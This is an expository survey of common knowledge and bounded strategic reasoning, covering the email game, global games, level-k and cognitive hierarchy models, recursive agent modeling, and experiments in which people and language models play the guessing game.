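Under the usual assumptions about knowledge, the list and fixed-point definitions of common knowledge are equivalent. The proof assumes that someone who knows each of infinitely many statements also knows all of them together. Barwise thought the fixed point was the best analysis of common knowledge, and that the shared situation helps explain how people use it.

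*Who's afraid of common knowledge?* (Sbardolini, 2024) argues against some critics' objection that a finite mind cannot hold infinitely many pieces of knowledge. People understand the natural numbers through a finite rule, and the fixed-point definition of common knowledge is also a finite rule, so nobody has to check the levels one by one.

### How one event supplies every level

Lewis explained where the levels come from. Suppose Bob makes an announcement that meets four conditions. Ann and Bob both know that he made it. Anyone who knows that he made it can tell that both of them know. The announcement gives each of them reason to conclude that he will join. Each knows that the other draws the same conclusions from it.

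Ann concludes that Bob will join. She knows that Bob draws the same conclusions as she does, so she concludes that he expects her to believe he will join. Bob must be able to reach the matching conclusion about her, and she can work that out too. Each conclusion is a premise for the next. Lewis deliberately wrote of reasons to believe rather than beliefs, so Ann doesn't have to think all of this through.

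A well-known puzzle shows what can happen when one level is missing. In the version Halpern and Moses (1990) give in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, two children in a group, Alice and Bob, have mud on their foreheads. Each child can see every forehead except their own. Their father says that at least one child is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether any of them can prove that their own forehead is muddy. The children all answer at the same time.

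Both Alice and Bob already knew that someone was muddy. But Alice didn't know that Bob knew, because if her own forehead were clean, he would see no mud at all. After the announcement, Bob would answer "yes" to the first question if he saw no mud. He answers "no", so Alice realises that she must be muddy and says "yes" to the second question, as does Bob by the same reasoning. Without the announcement, Alice would have learned nothing from Bob's "no", however often their father asked. In general, k muddy children need k levels of knowledge and start with k − 1. Telling each child privately would not have helped, because the children would have learned nothing about what the others knew.

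Aumann proved in 1976 that if two agents have a common prior and their estimates of some probability are common knowledge, then the estimates are equal. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ann's estimate of the probability of rain is 0.7. Then her estimate is 0.7 in every situation that she and Bob have to take into account, at any level. The prior probability of rain given what they commonly know is the average of her estimates over those situations, so it is also 0.7. If Bob's estimate is common knowledge too, it must equal the same average. So if Ann and Bob openly disagree, either they started from different priors or their estimates are not common knowledge.

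### Two generals and a messenger

The muddy children need only a finite number of levels. Halpern and Moses contrast them with two generals camped on opposite hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. The generals will win if they attack together, and either will lose if he attacks alone. They can communicate only by a messenger, who may get lost or captured. Neither general will attack unless he is sure that the other will.

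General A sends General B a message to attack at dawn, and the messenger gets through. A doesn't know this, so he won't attack until B confirms. B sends a confirmation, but he doesn't know whether it has arrived, and he knows A won't attack without it. So B needs A to confirm receiving it, and A then needs to know that this second confirmation arrived.

No cleverer plan can avoid this. Suppose some plan guarantees that nobody attacks alone and that both generals attack after a certain number of deliveries, and take the plan that needs the fewest. It needs at least one, because otherwise B would never hear of the attack. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so the other general must attack even if it didn't. But then the last message was unnecessary, and a plan with one fewer delivery would have worked. This contradicts the choice of the plan with the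 fewest deliveries, so no such plan exists.

Halpern and Moses trace the problem to common knowledge. If the generals attack only when it is certain that both will, then the attack is common knowledge when it happens, but each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge about what the other knows. Their main interest was in computers, where processors that share one memory can have every level at once but processors that exchange messages over an unreliable network never can. They point out that processors can often safely act as if a fact were common knowledge anyway, provided they will never encounter anything that contradicts that assumption.

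### The electronic mail game

Unlike the generals, Ann and Bob don't insist on certainty. In the stag hunt, each should join if the chance that the other will join is at least 3/4. But *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) describes a game in which they don't do well even with a channel that loses only one message in a hundred.

In a version of his game with the stag hunt's payoffs, there is a stag half the time, and the usual payoffs apply: 4 each if both join, 0 for joining alone and 3 for working alone. The rest of the time there is no stag, and joining yields 0 whatever the other player does. Only Ann learns whether there is a stag. If there is, her computer automatically sends a message to Bob's, his automatically confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a 1 percent chance of being lost. Each player then sees how many messages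 his or her own computer has sent and decides whether to join.

If Ann's computer has sent nothing, there is no stag, so she works alone. If Bob's computer has sent nothing, there is a 99 percent chance there is no stag, so he works alone too.

Now suppose Ann's computer has sent one message and received no reply. Either her message went missing, which had a probability of 0.01, or it arrived and Bob's reply went missing, which had a probability of 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The chance that it was her own message is therefore

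0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0099) = 1 / (2 − 0.01) ≈ 0.5025

In that case Bob's computer has sent nothing and he is working alone. So the chance that he joins is at most 0.4975, well below 3/4, and Ann should work alone even though she knows there is a stag. Bob is in the same position when his computer has sent one message, since there is a 0.5025 chance that Ann never got it and is working alone for the reason just given.

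| Who is deciding | Messages sent | Chance that the other is working alone | Most that joining can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | (there is no stag) | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | at least 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Ann | 1 | at least 0.5025 | 1.99 |
| Bob | 1 | at least 0.5025 | 1.99 |
| Ann | 2 | at least 0.5025 | 1.99 |

The last row repeats indefinitely, so neither of them ever joins. A typical exchange runs to about a hundred messages, and by then they have dozens of levels of knowledge that there is a stag. Making the channel more reliable doesn't help, because some message eventually goes missing, and whoever is waiting for a reply always thinks it slightly more likely that their own message was lost than that the reply was.

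Each step that leads to this result is very small. Suppose Ann and Bob agreed to join as soon as they knew there was a stag. When there was one, they would both turn up 99 percent of the time, and Ann would average 3.96 and Bob 3.99. Ann could gain an average of 0.02 by staying at home whenever she got no reply. If Bob expected this, he should join only after hearing from her a second time. Ann should then wait for a second reply, and so on, until each is left with 3.

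The result also depends on there being no limit to the confirmations. If Ann's computer sent a single message and Bob's could not reply, Ann would be 99 percent sure that Bob had received it. If he joined on receiving it, her expected payoff from joining would be 3.96, and he would be right to join. So Ann and Bob would do better with one message than with unlimited confirmations. *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (Lederman 2017) mentions Rubinstein's general observation that with any fixed limit on the number of messages, new equilibria appear in which the players join once enough messages have arrived. Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson later built on this observation.

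### Common p-belief

Ann and Bob have common *p*-belief after one message but lack it after a hundred. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet introduced this idea in 1989 by replacing knowledge, at every level of common knowledge, with a sufficiently strong belief. A fact is common *p*-belief if everyone gives it a probability of at least *p*, everyone gives a probability of at least *p* to everyone's doing so, and so on without end.

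Common p-belief can also be defined as a fixed point. An event is *p-evident* if, whenever it happens, everyone gives it a probability of at least p. A fact is common p-belief when some p-evident event has happened that leads everyone to give the fact a probability of at least p.

In the stag hunt, the value of p that matters is 3/4. Suppose a 3/4-evident event happens only when there is a stag, and Ann and Bob each plan to join if they give the event a probability of at least 3/4. Whenever the event happens, both give it at least that probability, so both join. An agent who gives the event a probability of at least 3/4 therefore gets at least 3 on average by joining, and working alone gives 3.

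The argument also works in the other direction. Consider all the cases in which there is a stag and both agents join. In any of these cases, it is rational for Ann to join only if she thinks there is at least a 3/4 chance that there is a stag and Bob is joining. She knows that she is joining, so she gives a probability of at least 3/4 to being in one of these cases, and so does Bob. The cases therefore make up a 3/4-evident event. So if both are rational, they can hunt the stag together only when it is common 3/4-belief that there is one. This is the generals' theorem with 3/4 in place of certainty.

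In the electronic mail game, p never gets above 0.4975, however many messages arrive, because one player always thinks it more likely than not that the last message was lost. With a single message and no reply, p is 0.99. An announcement in a noisy room does nearly as well. If Ann and Bob each have an independent 90 percent chance of hearing it, whoever hears it assigns probability 0.9 to the other having heard it too, so it is common 0.9-belief that the announcement took place. Ann and Bob need one event that both are likely to have noticed, and a long chain of confirmations is a poor substitute.

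### When a little noise chooses the equilibrium

Players can lack common knowledge because messages go missing, but also because each observes the payoffs with a slight error. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme studied the second case in 1993 and called such games *global games*. Suppose that working alone yields x instead of 3, while the other payoffs of the stag hunt stay the same. Ann and Bob each get a private estimate of x that is off by at most 0.01. If x were common knowledge and anywhere between 0 and 4, both joining would be an equilibrium, and so would both staying at home.

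With the private estimates, only one of these remains. An agent whose estimate is well above 4 works alone, whatever the other does. Now take an agent whose estimate is just under 4. The other's estimate is about equally likely to be higher or lower than hers, so there is about an even chance that it is above 4 and he is working alone. Her expected payoff is then at most about 2 from joining and nearly 4 from working alone, so she works alone. The same reasoning then applies to an agent with a slightly lower estimate, and so on down to 2. A similar argument starts from estimates below 0, where joining is better whatever the other does, and continues up to 2. So both join if x is below 2, and both work alone if it is above 2.

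Ann and Bob therefore stay at home when x is 3. Both know x to within a hundredth, and each knows that the other's estimate is within two hundredths of his or her own. But each further level of knowledge about the other's knowledge adds another two hundredths of uncertainty, so after about fifty levels they can no longer rule out that x is above 4. Smaller errors would increase the number of levels this takes, but Ann and Bob would still stay at home.

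The chosen equilibrium, called *risk-dominant*, is the one in which each agent's action is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to take either action. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin used the same method in 1998 to study attacks on a currency, which succeed only if enough speculators join in. If speculators know the exact state of the economy and know that the others know it, there is a range of economic strength in which an attack may or may not happen. If each speculator's information instead contains a small private error, an attack happens only when the economy is weaker than a single critical level. But a public signal that is precise enough compared with the private ones makes both equilibria possible again.

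### Any rationalizable action can be singled out

In the electronic mail game and the global game, a small departure from common knowledge leads Ann and Bob to stay at home, which is the safer action. Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz proved in 2007 that other small departures can favour the riskier action instead. For any agent and any action that is rationalizable for her, there is a second agent whose beliefs are as close as one likes to hers, up to any chosen level, and for whom that action is the only rationalizable one. The theorem assumes only that, for each action, there is some conceivable circumstance in which it would be best whatever the others did.

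A variant of the electronic mail game shows how this can favour the hunt. Suppose that three times in four, game animals are so plentiful that anyone who joins the hunt gets 4, whether or not the other player does. The rest of the time, the payoffs are those of the stag hunt, and Ann's computer sends its message only then. The channel now loses three messages in four.

If Ann's computer has sent nothing, she joins. If Bob's computer has sent nothing, there is a 0.8 chance that game is plentiful, so his expected payoff from joining is at least 3.2. If Ann's computer has sent one message, there is a 0.8 chance that the message went missing, in which case Bob's computer has sent nothing and he is joining. Her expected payoff from joining is therefore also at least 3.2. The same is true at every later step, so both always join.

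If Ann's computer has sent fifty messages, then in both this game and the original she is certain that the payoffs are those of the stag hunt, certain that Bob is certain of this, and so on for dozens of levels. But she should join in this game and stay at home in the original. An observer who could measure only the first few levels of her beliefs couldn't tell which game she was playing, and so couldn't predict what she would do.

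This seems a serious problem for predicting behaviour from a rational agent's beliefs alone, though how serious depends on what counts as a small change in those beliefs. Neither version of Ann has common 3/4-belief that the payoffs are those of the stag hunt. If two agents' beliefs count as close only when they agree in this stricter sense, agents with nearly common knowledge can play nearly as they would with common knowledge. Whether high levels of belief about beliefs matter this much in practice also depends on whether real people reason about them.

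### What people do

Kyle Thomas and colleagues (2014), in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, gave participants a kind of stag hunt. Each could work alone for a guaranteed profit, or try to work with a partner for a larger profit that depended on the partner making the same choice. The experimenters varied how the pair learned the payoffs. In some conditions a messenger brought the news, and a participant knew only that the partner had heard it, or that the partner had been told the participant had heard it. In another, a loudspeaker broadcast the news to both. Participants tried to work together more often when the news came by loudspeaker than when it came by messenger.

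Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, had groups of 15 people choose between a safe option and a risky one. The safe option paid 20 in some rounds and 50 in others. The risky one paid an amount between 10 and 90, but only if enough of the group chose it. In some sessions everyone saw the exact amount, and in others each person saw a private figure within 10 of it. In both, most people settled on a cut-off and took the risk whenever the figure was above it. They were somewhat more willing to take the risk when the amount was public. Theory allows many equilibria when everyone sees the same amount, but the experimenters found little sign that behaviour became harder to predict.

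These results show that it matters to people whether information is public, but not that people reason through endless levels. Lederman makes this objection to both studies, and says that an informal sense of what is public explains the data equally well. Common p-belief also fits the loudspeaker result, since each participant can be fairly sure the other noticed the broadcast.

Lederman reports that in experiments on close relatives of the electronic mail game, first-time players often choose the joint action after only a few messages, although according to the theory they never should.

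### Whether rationality is common knowledge

Lederman disagrees with the many theorists who have concluded from the generals' story that coordination requires common knowledge. He thinks it would surely make sense for the generals to attack after seventeen messages. To show how odd it would be to hold back, he imagines them explaining to their queen that "with only seventeen messages, we just weren't ready to attack". The theory implies that they should hold back, so one of its assumptions must be false. He suggests dropping the assumption that the generals have common knowledge of each other's rationality.

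He proves that if the generals have only finitely many levels of belief in each other's rationality, however many that is, both can be rational and attack together without common belief that they will.

His model for the electronic mail game can be reworked with the stag hunt's payoffs. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Ann is the kind of person who joins after sending one message, even with no reply. Joining then would be a mistake, since it gives her at most 1.99. But if Bob's computer has sent one message, he puts the chance that she joins at about 80 percent, so joining gives him 3.2. A rational Ann who thinks Bob is probably like this should join after two messages, and so on. Neither player in the last pair needs to be irrational, as long as each suspects the other of having some such suspicion.

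Slight doubts about the partner's rationality are not enough, because with these payoffs a rational agent joins only if he thinks it more likely than not that his partner would join after one message fewer. But people may well hold beliefs this strong. In Lederman's example, one general reasons that any sensible person would attack after three messages, so he should attack after four.

Lederman also argues that the theory of individual choice does not support the assumption that rationality is common knowledge. The theory requires agents to respect the laws of logic, but another person's rationality is an ordinary fact about the world, which an agent can reasonably doubt. He compares the assumption to physicists' treatment of objects as points, which is convenient and often accurate but does not show that objects have no size.

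One reply is that a different assumption could be false. The generals' story, for instance, also assumes common knowledge that each general believes the obvious consequences of what he believes. Lederman accepts this reply and says that he is officially neutral about which of the shared assumptions is false.

Sbardolini replies that ordinary people probably do lack common knowledge, but that theories which assume it describe ideally rational people, who differ from us in kind. The electronic mail game would then correctly describe only how ideally rational people act. The experiments would not count against the theory, but the theory would no longer predict human behaviour, which is what many economists wanted it to do. On that point Lederman's argument seems stronger.

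Sbardolini describes the central example of Lederman's *Uncommon Knowledge*, in which Ann and Bob look at a boat with a three-metre mast. For all Ann knows, the mast looks very slightly shorter to Bob than it does to her. If it does, then for all Bob knows, it looks shorter still to Ann. Repeating this step shows that they lack common knowledge that the mast is even one metre tall. Lederman holds that the same argument defeats approximations to common knowledge, such as common p-belief, but he goes too far if he thinks common p-belief is always out of reach.

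The chain is much like the one in a global game, and it works only if no height along the way can be ruled out. According to Sbardolini, Daniel Immerman replies that people sometimes know that things could not have looked otherwise. If Ann and Bob both know that boats in this harbour have either a three-metre mast or none, the chain stops after the first few centimetres.

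## Stopping the regress after a few steps

In the electronic mail game and the global game, Ann and Bob are led to stay home only if they follow an argument through many levels of beliefs about beliefs. Most people seem to stop after one or two. Theories of *level-k reasoning* start from this observation. A level-0 agent acts without thinking about anyone else. A level-1 agent best responds to a level-0 agent, a level-2 agent best responds to a level-1 agent, and so on. Ann at level 3, for example, holds the characterisation f₁(f₂(f₁(c))), where c belongs to an imagined level-0 Bob.

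Stopping the regress always gives an answer after finitely many steps, but it drops *mutual consistency*, the requirement that what each agent believes about the other is true.

*Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) applies the idea to Keynes's newspaper competition. A level-0 reader picks the faces she likes best, and a level-1 reader picks those she thinks other people like best. Keynes's "third degree" is then level 2. His competition is a poor way to measure how many steps people reason, because readers who stop at different levels may well pick the same faces, but a small change to the rules fixes this.

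### Two thirds of the average

Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever is closest to two thirds of the average. If level-0 players pick at random, their average is 50. A level-1 player therefore picks two thirds of 50, which is 33.3, a level-2 player picks 22.2, and a level-3 player picks 14.8. At level k the guess is

50 × (2/3)ᵏ

which gets closer and closer to 0. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0, because in any other case whoever picks the highest number would have a better chance with a lower one.

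In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had groups of 15 to 18 people play this game for four rounds, seated too far apart to talk. The winner of each round got 20 German marks, or about $13. The target was two thirds of the average in four sessions, which had 67 players in total. It was half the average in three other sessions and four thirds of the average in another three.

When the target was two thirds of the average guess, the average first guess was 36.73, and nobody picked 0. Almost half of the guesses were close to 33 or 22, with few in between, and at most a tenth were at level 3 or beyond. One player in ten picked a number above 67, although the target can't be that high.

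A player could also reach 0 by elimination, starting from 100. No target can exceed 66.7, so nobody should guess more than that. Then no target can exceed 44.4, and so on. The sessions where the target was four thirds of the average help distinguish the two kinds of reasoning. Elimination rules out nothing there, while best responses that start from 50 lead to 66.7 and 88.9. The guesses clustered around those numbers too, so most people seem to begin at 50. The players' written comments also fitted this account.

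After each round, Nagel wrote all the guesses on the blackboard. The guesses fell from round to round, and in one session the median went from 35 to 3. They fell mainly because players started reasoning from the previous round's average, which kept dropping, instead of from 50. The players weren't reasoning more deeply, as the most common choice stayed around level 2 when measured from that average.

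### A mixture of levels

A level-2 player believes that everyone else is at level 1, which is an odd thing to be sure of. In 2004 the economists Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed a *cognitive hierarchy*, in which each player expects a mixture of all the levels below her own. They assumed that the share of players at level k follows a Poisson distribution:

f(k) = e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!

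The single number τ is the average level in the population. A player at level k knows the relative shares of the levels below k and scales them up so that they add to 1. Camerer, Ho and Chong found that a τ of about 1.5 fits the data from many games.

With that value, a level-2 player thinks that 40 percent of the others are at level 0 and 60 percent at level 1. She expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, so she picks 26.7.

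| Level | Share of players when τ = 1.5 | Guess in the level-k model | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

As the level rises, guesses fall towards 0 in the level-k model but level off at about 22.3 in the cognitive hierarchy. This is also the winning number, because the population's average guess is 33.5. High-level players have a nearly correct picture of the others, since they leave out only the few who think as far as they do. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) treats the two models as the ends of one scale. It multiplies the weight of each lower level by a factor that shrinks with distance from the player's own level. If the factor shrinks as fast as possible, only the next level down counts, as in the level-k model, and if it doesn't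 shrink at all, the result is the cognitive hierarchy.

### The agent at the bottom

The stag hunt has no natural starting point like 50 in the guessing game, and the choice of starting point determines what the higher levels do. Suppose a level-0 agent joins with probability q. If q is above 3/4, a level-1 agent joins, and so does every level above it. If q is below 3/4, every level from 1 upwards works alone. The cognitive hierarchy has the same threshold, because the higher levels in the mix all join if q is above 3/4 and all work alone if it is below, so the average probability of joining stays on the same side of 3/4 as q.

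| Level-0 agent | q | Level 1 and above |
|---|---|---|
| Picks at random | 1/2 | Work alone |
| Picks the action with the best possible result | 1 | Join |
| Picks the action with the least bad possible result | 0 | Work alone |

All three are reasonable descriptions of someone who doesn't think about the other player. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, use something like the second, in which a level-0 player counts on getting every bonus that depends on the opponent. They note that the third rule would give the same starting point in one of their games. In the stag hunt the two rules give opposite answers, and no amount of further reasoning corrects a bad choice between them. (Some theorists use level-k reasoning to explain how people settle on an option that stands out, which also puts the explanation into level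 0.)

The level also matters for Holmes and Moriarty, because Morgenstern's chain stops at a different point for each level. If a level-0 Moriarty goes to Dover, a level-1 Holmes gets off at Canterbury, a level-3 Holmes goes to Dover, and a level-5 Holmes gets off at Canterbury. Someone who sees Holmes get off at Canterbury can't tell whether he is at level 1 or level 5.

### Robots that model each other

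Designers of artificial agents face the same choice, since a program must stop somewhere. In *A Rigorous, Operational Formalization of Recursive Modeling*, Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee (1995) describe the Recursive Modeling Method, which they first developed for robots in a nuclear reactor. An agent writes down its own payoffs and one or more models of the other agent, each with a probability. A model may describe a rational agent, with payoffs and models of its own, or something that isn't rational, such as a piece of furniture, which will probably stay where it is. If the agent has no information about the other, the model gives each of the other's actions the same probability. They argue that a real agent always runs out of information at some depth, so the nesting has to end.

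In their example, two robots survey a dangerous site from two observation points. The view from the low point is worth 2 and the view from the high point is worth 4. Both robots benefit from whatever either of them sees, but a second look from the same point adds nothing. Getting to the low point costs the first robot 1 and the second robot 2. Getting to the high point costs the first robot 2 and the second robot 1. The first robot's payoffs are therefore:

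| | Second goes to low point | Second goes to high point | Second stays put |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First goes to low point** | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| **First goes to high point** | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| **First stays put** | 2 | 4 | 0 |

There are trees between the second robot and the high point, and the first robot thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that the second can see through them. It has no idea what the second robot expects of it. It solves the problem from the bottom up:

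1. At the bottom, the second robot gives equal probabilities to all the actions it thinks the first robot has.
2. If the second robot doesn't know about the high point, going to the low point gains it nothing, while staying put gives it an average of 1. It stays put.
3. If it does know about the high point, going there gives it an average of 3.67, against 1.33 for the low point and 2 for staying put. It goes to the high point.
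4. The first robot therefore expects the second to go to the high point with probability 0.1 and to stay put with probability 0.9. Its own average payoff is 1.4 at the low point, 2 at the high point and 0.4 if it stays put, so it goes to the high point.

If the first robot thought there was more than a 1/4 chance that the second could see through the trees, it would do better to take the low point and leave the high one to the second. Its decision therefore depends on how it thinks the second robot sees the site.

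Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee prefer this to looking for an equilibrium, which they think requires too much common knowledge and doesn't determine which equilibrium to expect. For example, if both robots could see everything, three combinations of definite actions would be equilibria. They also defend the equal probabilities at the bottom as an accurate expression of a lack of information. That seems too generous, because the probabilities depend on how many actions the modeller lists. The second robot gives the first a 1/2 chance of staying put if it doesn't know about the high point and a 1/3 chance if it does. In the stag hunt, equal probabilities at the bottom keep Ann at home no matter how many levels she adds above them.

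### Beliefs that change with each observation

The two robots decide only once, but in 2005 Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi extended nested modelling to agents that act repeatedly and learn as they go. They began with the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, a standard model of a single agent in a world it can't fully see. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state of the world and revises these probabilities after every action and observation. It then picks the action it expects to bring the most reward in the long run.

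In an *interactive POMDP*, a state includes a model of the other agent as well as the physical world. Write S for the set of physical states and M for the set of models of the other agent. The states that a level-l agent has beliefs about are then

S × M at level l − 1

A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats the other agent's actions as noise. The equation for the full set of types had the same unknown on both sides, but here each higher level is defined using the level below it, so the definition ends at level 0.

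In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's main example, there is a tiger behind one of two doors and gold behind the other. An agent can open a door or listen for the tiger, and listening gives the right answer 85 percent of the time. Suppose Ann has no idea where the tiger is, listens, and hears it on the left. She now thinks there is a 0.85 probability that it is behind the left door. If she thinks Bob also had no idea and was listening too, she has to consider what he heard. The chance that he also heard the tiger on the left is 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745. She now needs two models of Bob instead of one, and the next round of listening will split them again.

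The computation required rises steeply with depth. If an agent considers m models of the other at each level, solving an interactive POMDP with l levels takes about as much work as solving mˡ ordinary POMDPs. With ten models at each level, going from one level to three raises the number from ten to a thousand, and even a single POMDP can be very hard to solve. An artificial agent therefore has a reason to stop early even if it has more information to use.

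### Letting the models refer back

Ya'akov Gal and Avi Pfeffer's *networks of influence diagrams* (2008) offer another way to end the nesting. An influence diagram shows a decision's available actions, chance events and payoffs. In a network, each diagram is one view of the situation, and an arrow from one diagram to another means that, in the first view, some agent may be deciding according to the second. If the arrows form no loops, the network can be solved from the bottom up, like the robots' problem. A loop has no bottom, so the diagrams in it have to be solved together as an equilibrium.

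For example, suppose Ann thinks there is an 80 percent chance that Bob sees the stag hunt exactly as she does, including what she thinks of him, and a 20 percent chance that he works alone out of habit. Her prediction of Bob then depends on what agents with her view do. If they join, Bob joins with probability 0.8, so Ann is right to join. If they work alone, she is right to work alone too. In a third solution, they join with probability 15/16. Ann no longer needs a level-0 agent, but she again has several fixed points and no way to choose between them.

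### Each thinks the other is a step behind

If Ann and Bob are both at level 2, each wrongly believes that the other is at level 1. If Ann is at level 3 and Bob is at level 2, she is right about him, but he wrongly believes that she is at level 1. They can't both be right, because each would have to be exactly one level above the other. The cognitive hierarchy model reduces this error but doesn't remove it. No player in it expects to meet another at the same level, although a third of the population is at level 1 when τ is 1.5.

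The mistake doesn't always show. In the stag hunt, if level-0 agents join, Ann and Bob both join as well, and each predicts the other's action correctly for the wrong reason. In the guessing game, the mistake shows as soon as they see the average.

One reply, supported by Nagel's results, is that people do make this mistake, so a theory of behaviour should include it. This reply is more useful for predicting people than for designing agents, because a designer who gives two robots the same depth of reasoning knows in advance that each will underestimate the other.

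Another reply is that a player who stops early may be right to do so. In Nagel's two-thirds sessions, the best first guess would have been about 25, which is close to level 2, and about a quarter of the players guessed near there. A player who had worked out the equilibrium and picked 0 would have lost. A guess of 22 may therefore come from someone who can't reason further or from someone who doesn't expect the others to. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) cites evidence that players adjust to their opponents, picking lower numbers against graduate students than against undergraduates.

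The two-player game helps to separate these explanations. Two thirds of the average of two numbers is always closer to the lower one, so 0 can't lose, whatever the other player picks. Yet *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which only 10 percent of undergraduates and 37 percent of the audience at conferences on decision-making picked 0. Low expectations of the other player can't explain this, so some of the shallow reasoning must be a real limitation.

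### How far language models go

Alekseenko and colleagues recently had five large language models play 16 versions of the guessing game that people had already played, collecting 50 answers from each model in each version. In the version that copies Nagel's two-thirds sessions, all five models guessed lower on average than her players did.

| Player | Average guess against undergraduates | Against people with low reasoning scores | Against people with high reasoning scores |
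|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 22.24 | 23.86 | 19.38 |
| GPT-4o | 22.01 | 30.44 | 8.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.22 | 27.88 | 8.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.86 | 24.92 | 0.38 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.80 | 23.10 | 0.46 |
| Nagel's players | 36.73 | | |

Guessing lower does not always bring a player closer to winning. Nagel's players guessed 36.73 on average, and two thirds of that is about 24.5, so the two GPT models would have come much closer to winning against them than Llama.

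The last two columns show that every model adjusted to the opponents it was told about, most by a wide margin. But the instructions also told each model that it had the same skills and intelligence as its opponents, so some of the change may come from role-playing. The numbers also depend on wording. When Alekseenko and colleagues rephrased the instructions, GPT-4o mini's average against undergraduates rose from 22.24 to 33.52. None of the models reliably found the winning choice in the two-player game.

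*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) changed only the opponents. It had 28 models play against humans, against other AI models, and against AI models "like you", 50 times each. Twenty-one models guessed clearly lower against AI models, with a typical median of 20 against humans and 0 against either kind of AI. The other seven, mostly older or smaller, showed no clear or consistent adjustment. GPT-3.5 Turbo's median was 50 against all three kinds of opponent, and GPT-4.1 nano's was 0.

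Kim takes the adjustment as a sign of self-awareness. It seems enough that these models predict AI opponents will reason further than people do, which they could have learned from what people write about AI. Adding the words "like you" made little further difference, lowering the models' medians by 1.15 on average. Kim warns that the results may depend on his wording.

The guessing game also has a weakness as a test because these models' training text contains many discussions of it. Zhang and Sarkar therefore built games with unfamiliar numbers in which each level, up to at least level 9, leads to a different action. In one, two players each ask for an amount from 50 to 70 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly 2 less than the other gets a bonus of 24, and one who asks for exactly 1 less gets a bonus of 8. A level-0 player asks for 70, a level-1 player for 68, a level-2 player for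 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10.

Four models played against opponents at levels 0 to 9. In some trials the instructions described the opponent's level, and in others the model saw only 30 of the opponent's past choices, which contained some random variation. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers in this game and in a five-player game where the correct answer jumps up and down as the level changes.

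| Model | Asking game, level described | Asking game, level inferred | Five-player game, level described | Five-player game, level inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0 | 90.5 | 86.0 | 64.4 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5 | 80.5 | 86.7 | 55.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5 | 90.0 | 71.1 | 65.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 | 81.0 | 41.1 | 61.1 |

Three of the models could follow a chain of up to ten best responses most of the time, far more steps than people take in Nagel's game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 calculated the individual steps correctly but usually stopped one short against opponents above level 3, so it made the same choice as its opponent instead of the best response to it. Inferring an opponent's level from past choices was much harder in some games. The models were right 10 to 18 percent of the time in an auction where even the losers pay their bids, and less than 3 percent of the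 time in a bargaining game. They seem better at carrying out a given number of steps than at judging how many the opponent will take, and that judgement decides who wins the guessing game.

A group of copies of one model may also lack the mixture of levels found among people. Teo tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of models, in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026). In the guessing game, each size kept to one or two numbers, while people's guesses were spread over several levels. Making the output more random only widened the spread around the same numbers. The paper is a working draft about small models, and newer models may differ.

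*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* reports a laboratory experiment with real money in which people guessed significantly lower against language models than against other people, mainly because more of them chose 0. Those who chose 0 said they expected the models to reason well and, more surprisingly, to cooperate. Whether 0 is a good choice depends on whom the models think they are playing. Twelve of Kim's 28 models had a median guess of 0 when playing other models, but between 12.5 and 22 when playing people.

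## When agents are aware of different possibilities

Players in the guessing game can misjudge how far the others will reason, but they all know the rules. In other situations, two agents may have different ideas of what each of them can do or wants, without realising that their ideas differ.

### Each side plays the game it sees

Peter Bennett, an operational researcher, proposed the *hypergame* in 1977 to model agents who are aware of different possibilities. It replaces the single game with one game for each player, made up of the players, actions and preferences as that player sees them. *Modeling Systems of Holding Back as Hypergames* (Sasaki, Hämäläinen and Saarinen, 2015) uses one to describe a long-married couple in which each spouse would like more romance but thinks the other wouldn't.

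The husband sees the game below. The numbers rank the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with his own ranking first.

| The husband's view | Wife is romantic | Wife holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Husband is romantic** | 4, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Husband holds back** | 3, 1 | 2, 4 |

He thinks his wife prefers to hold back whatever he does, so he holds back too. His wife sees the mirror image of this game and holds back for the same reason. Combining his real preferences with hers gives a different game:

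| The real preferences | Wife is romantic | Wife holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Husband is romantic** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Husband holds back** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

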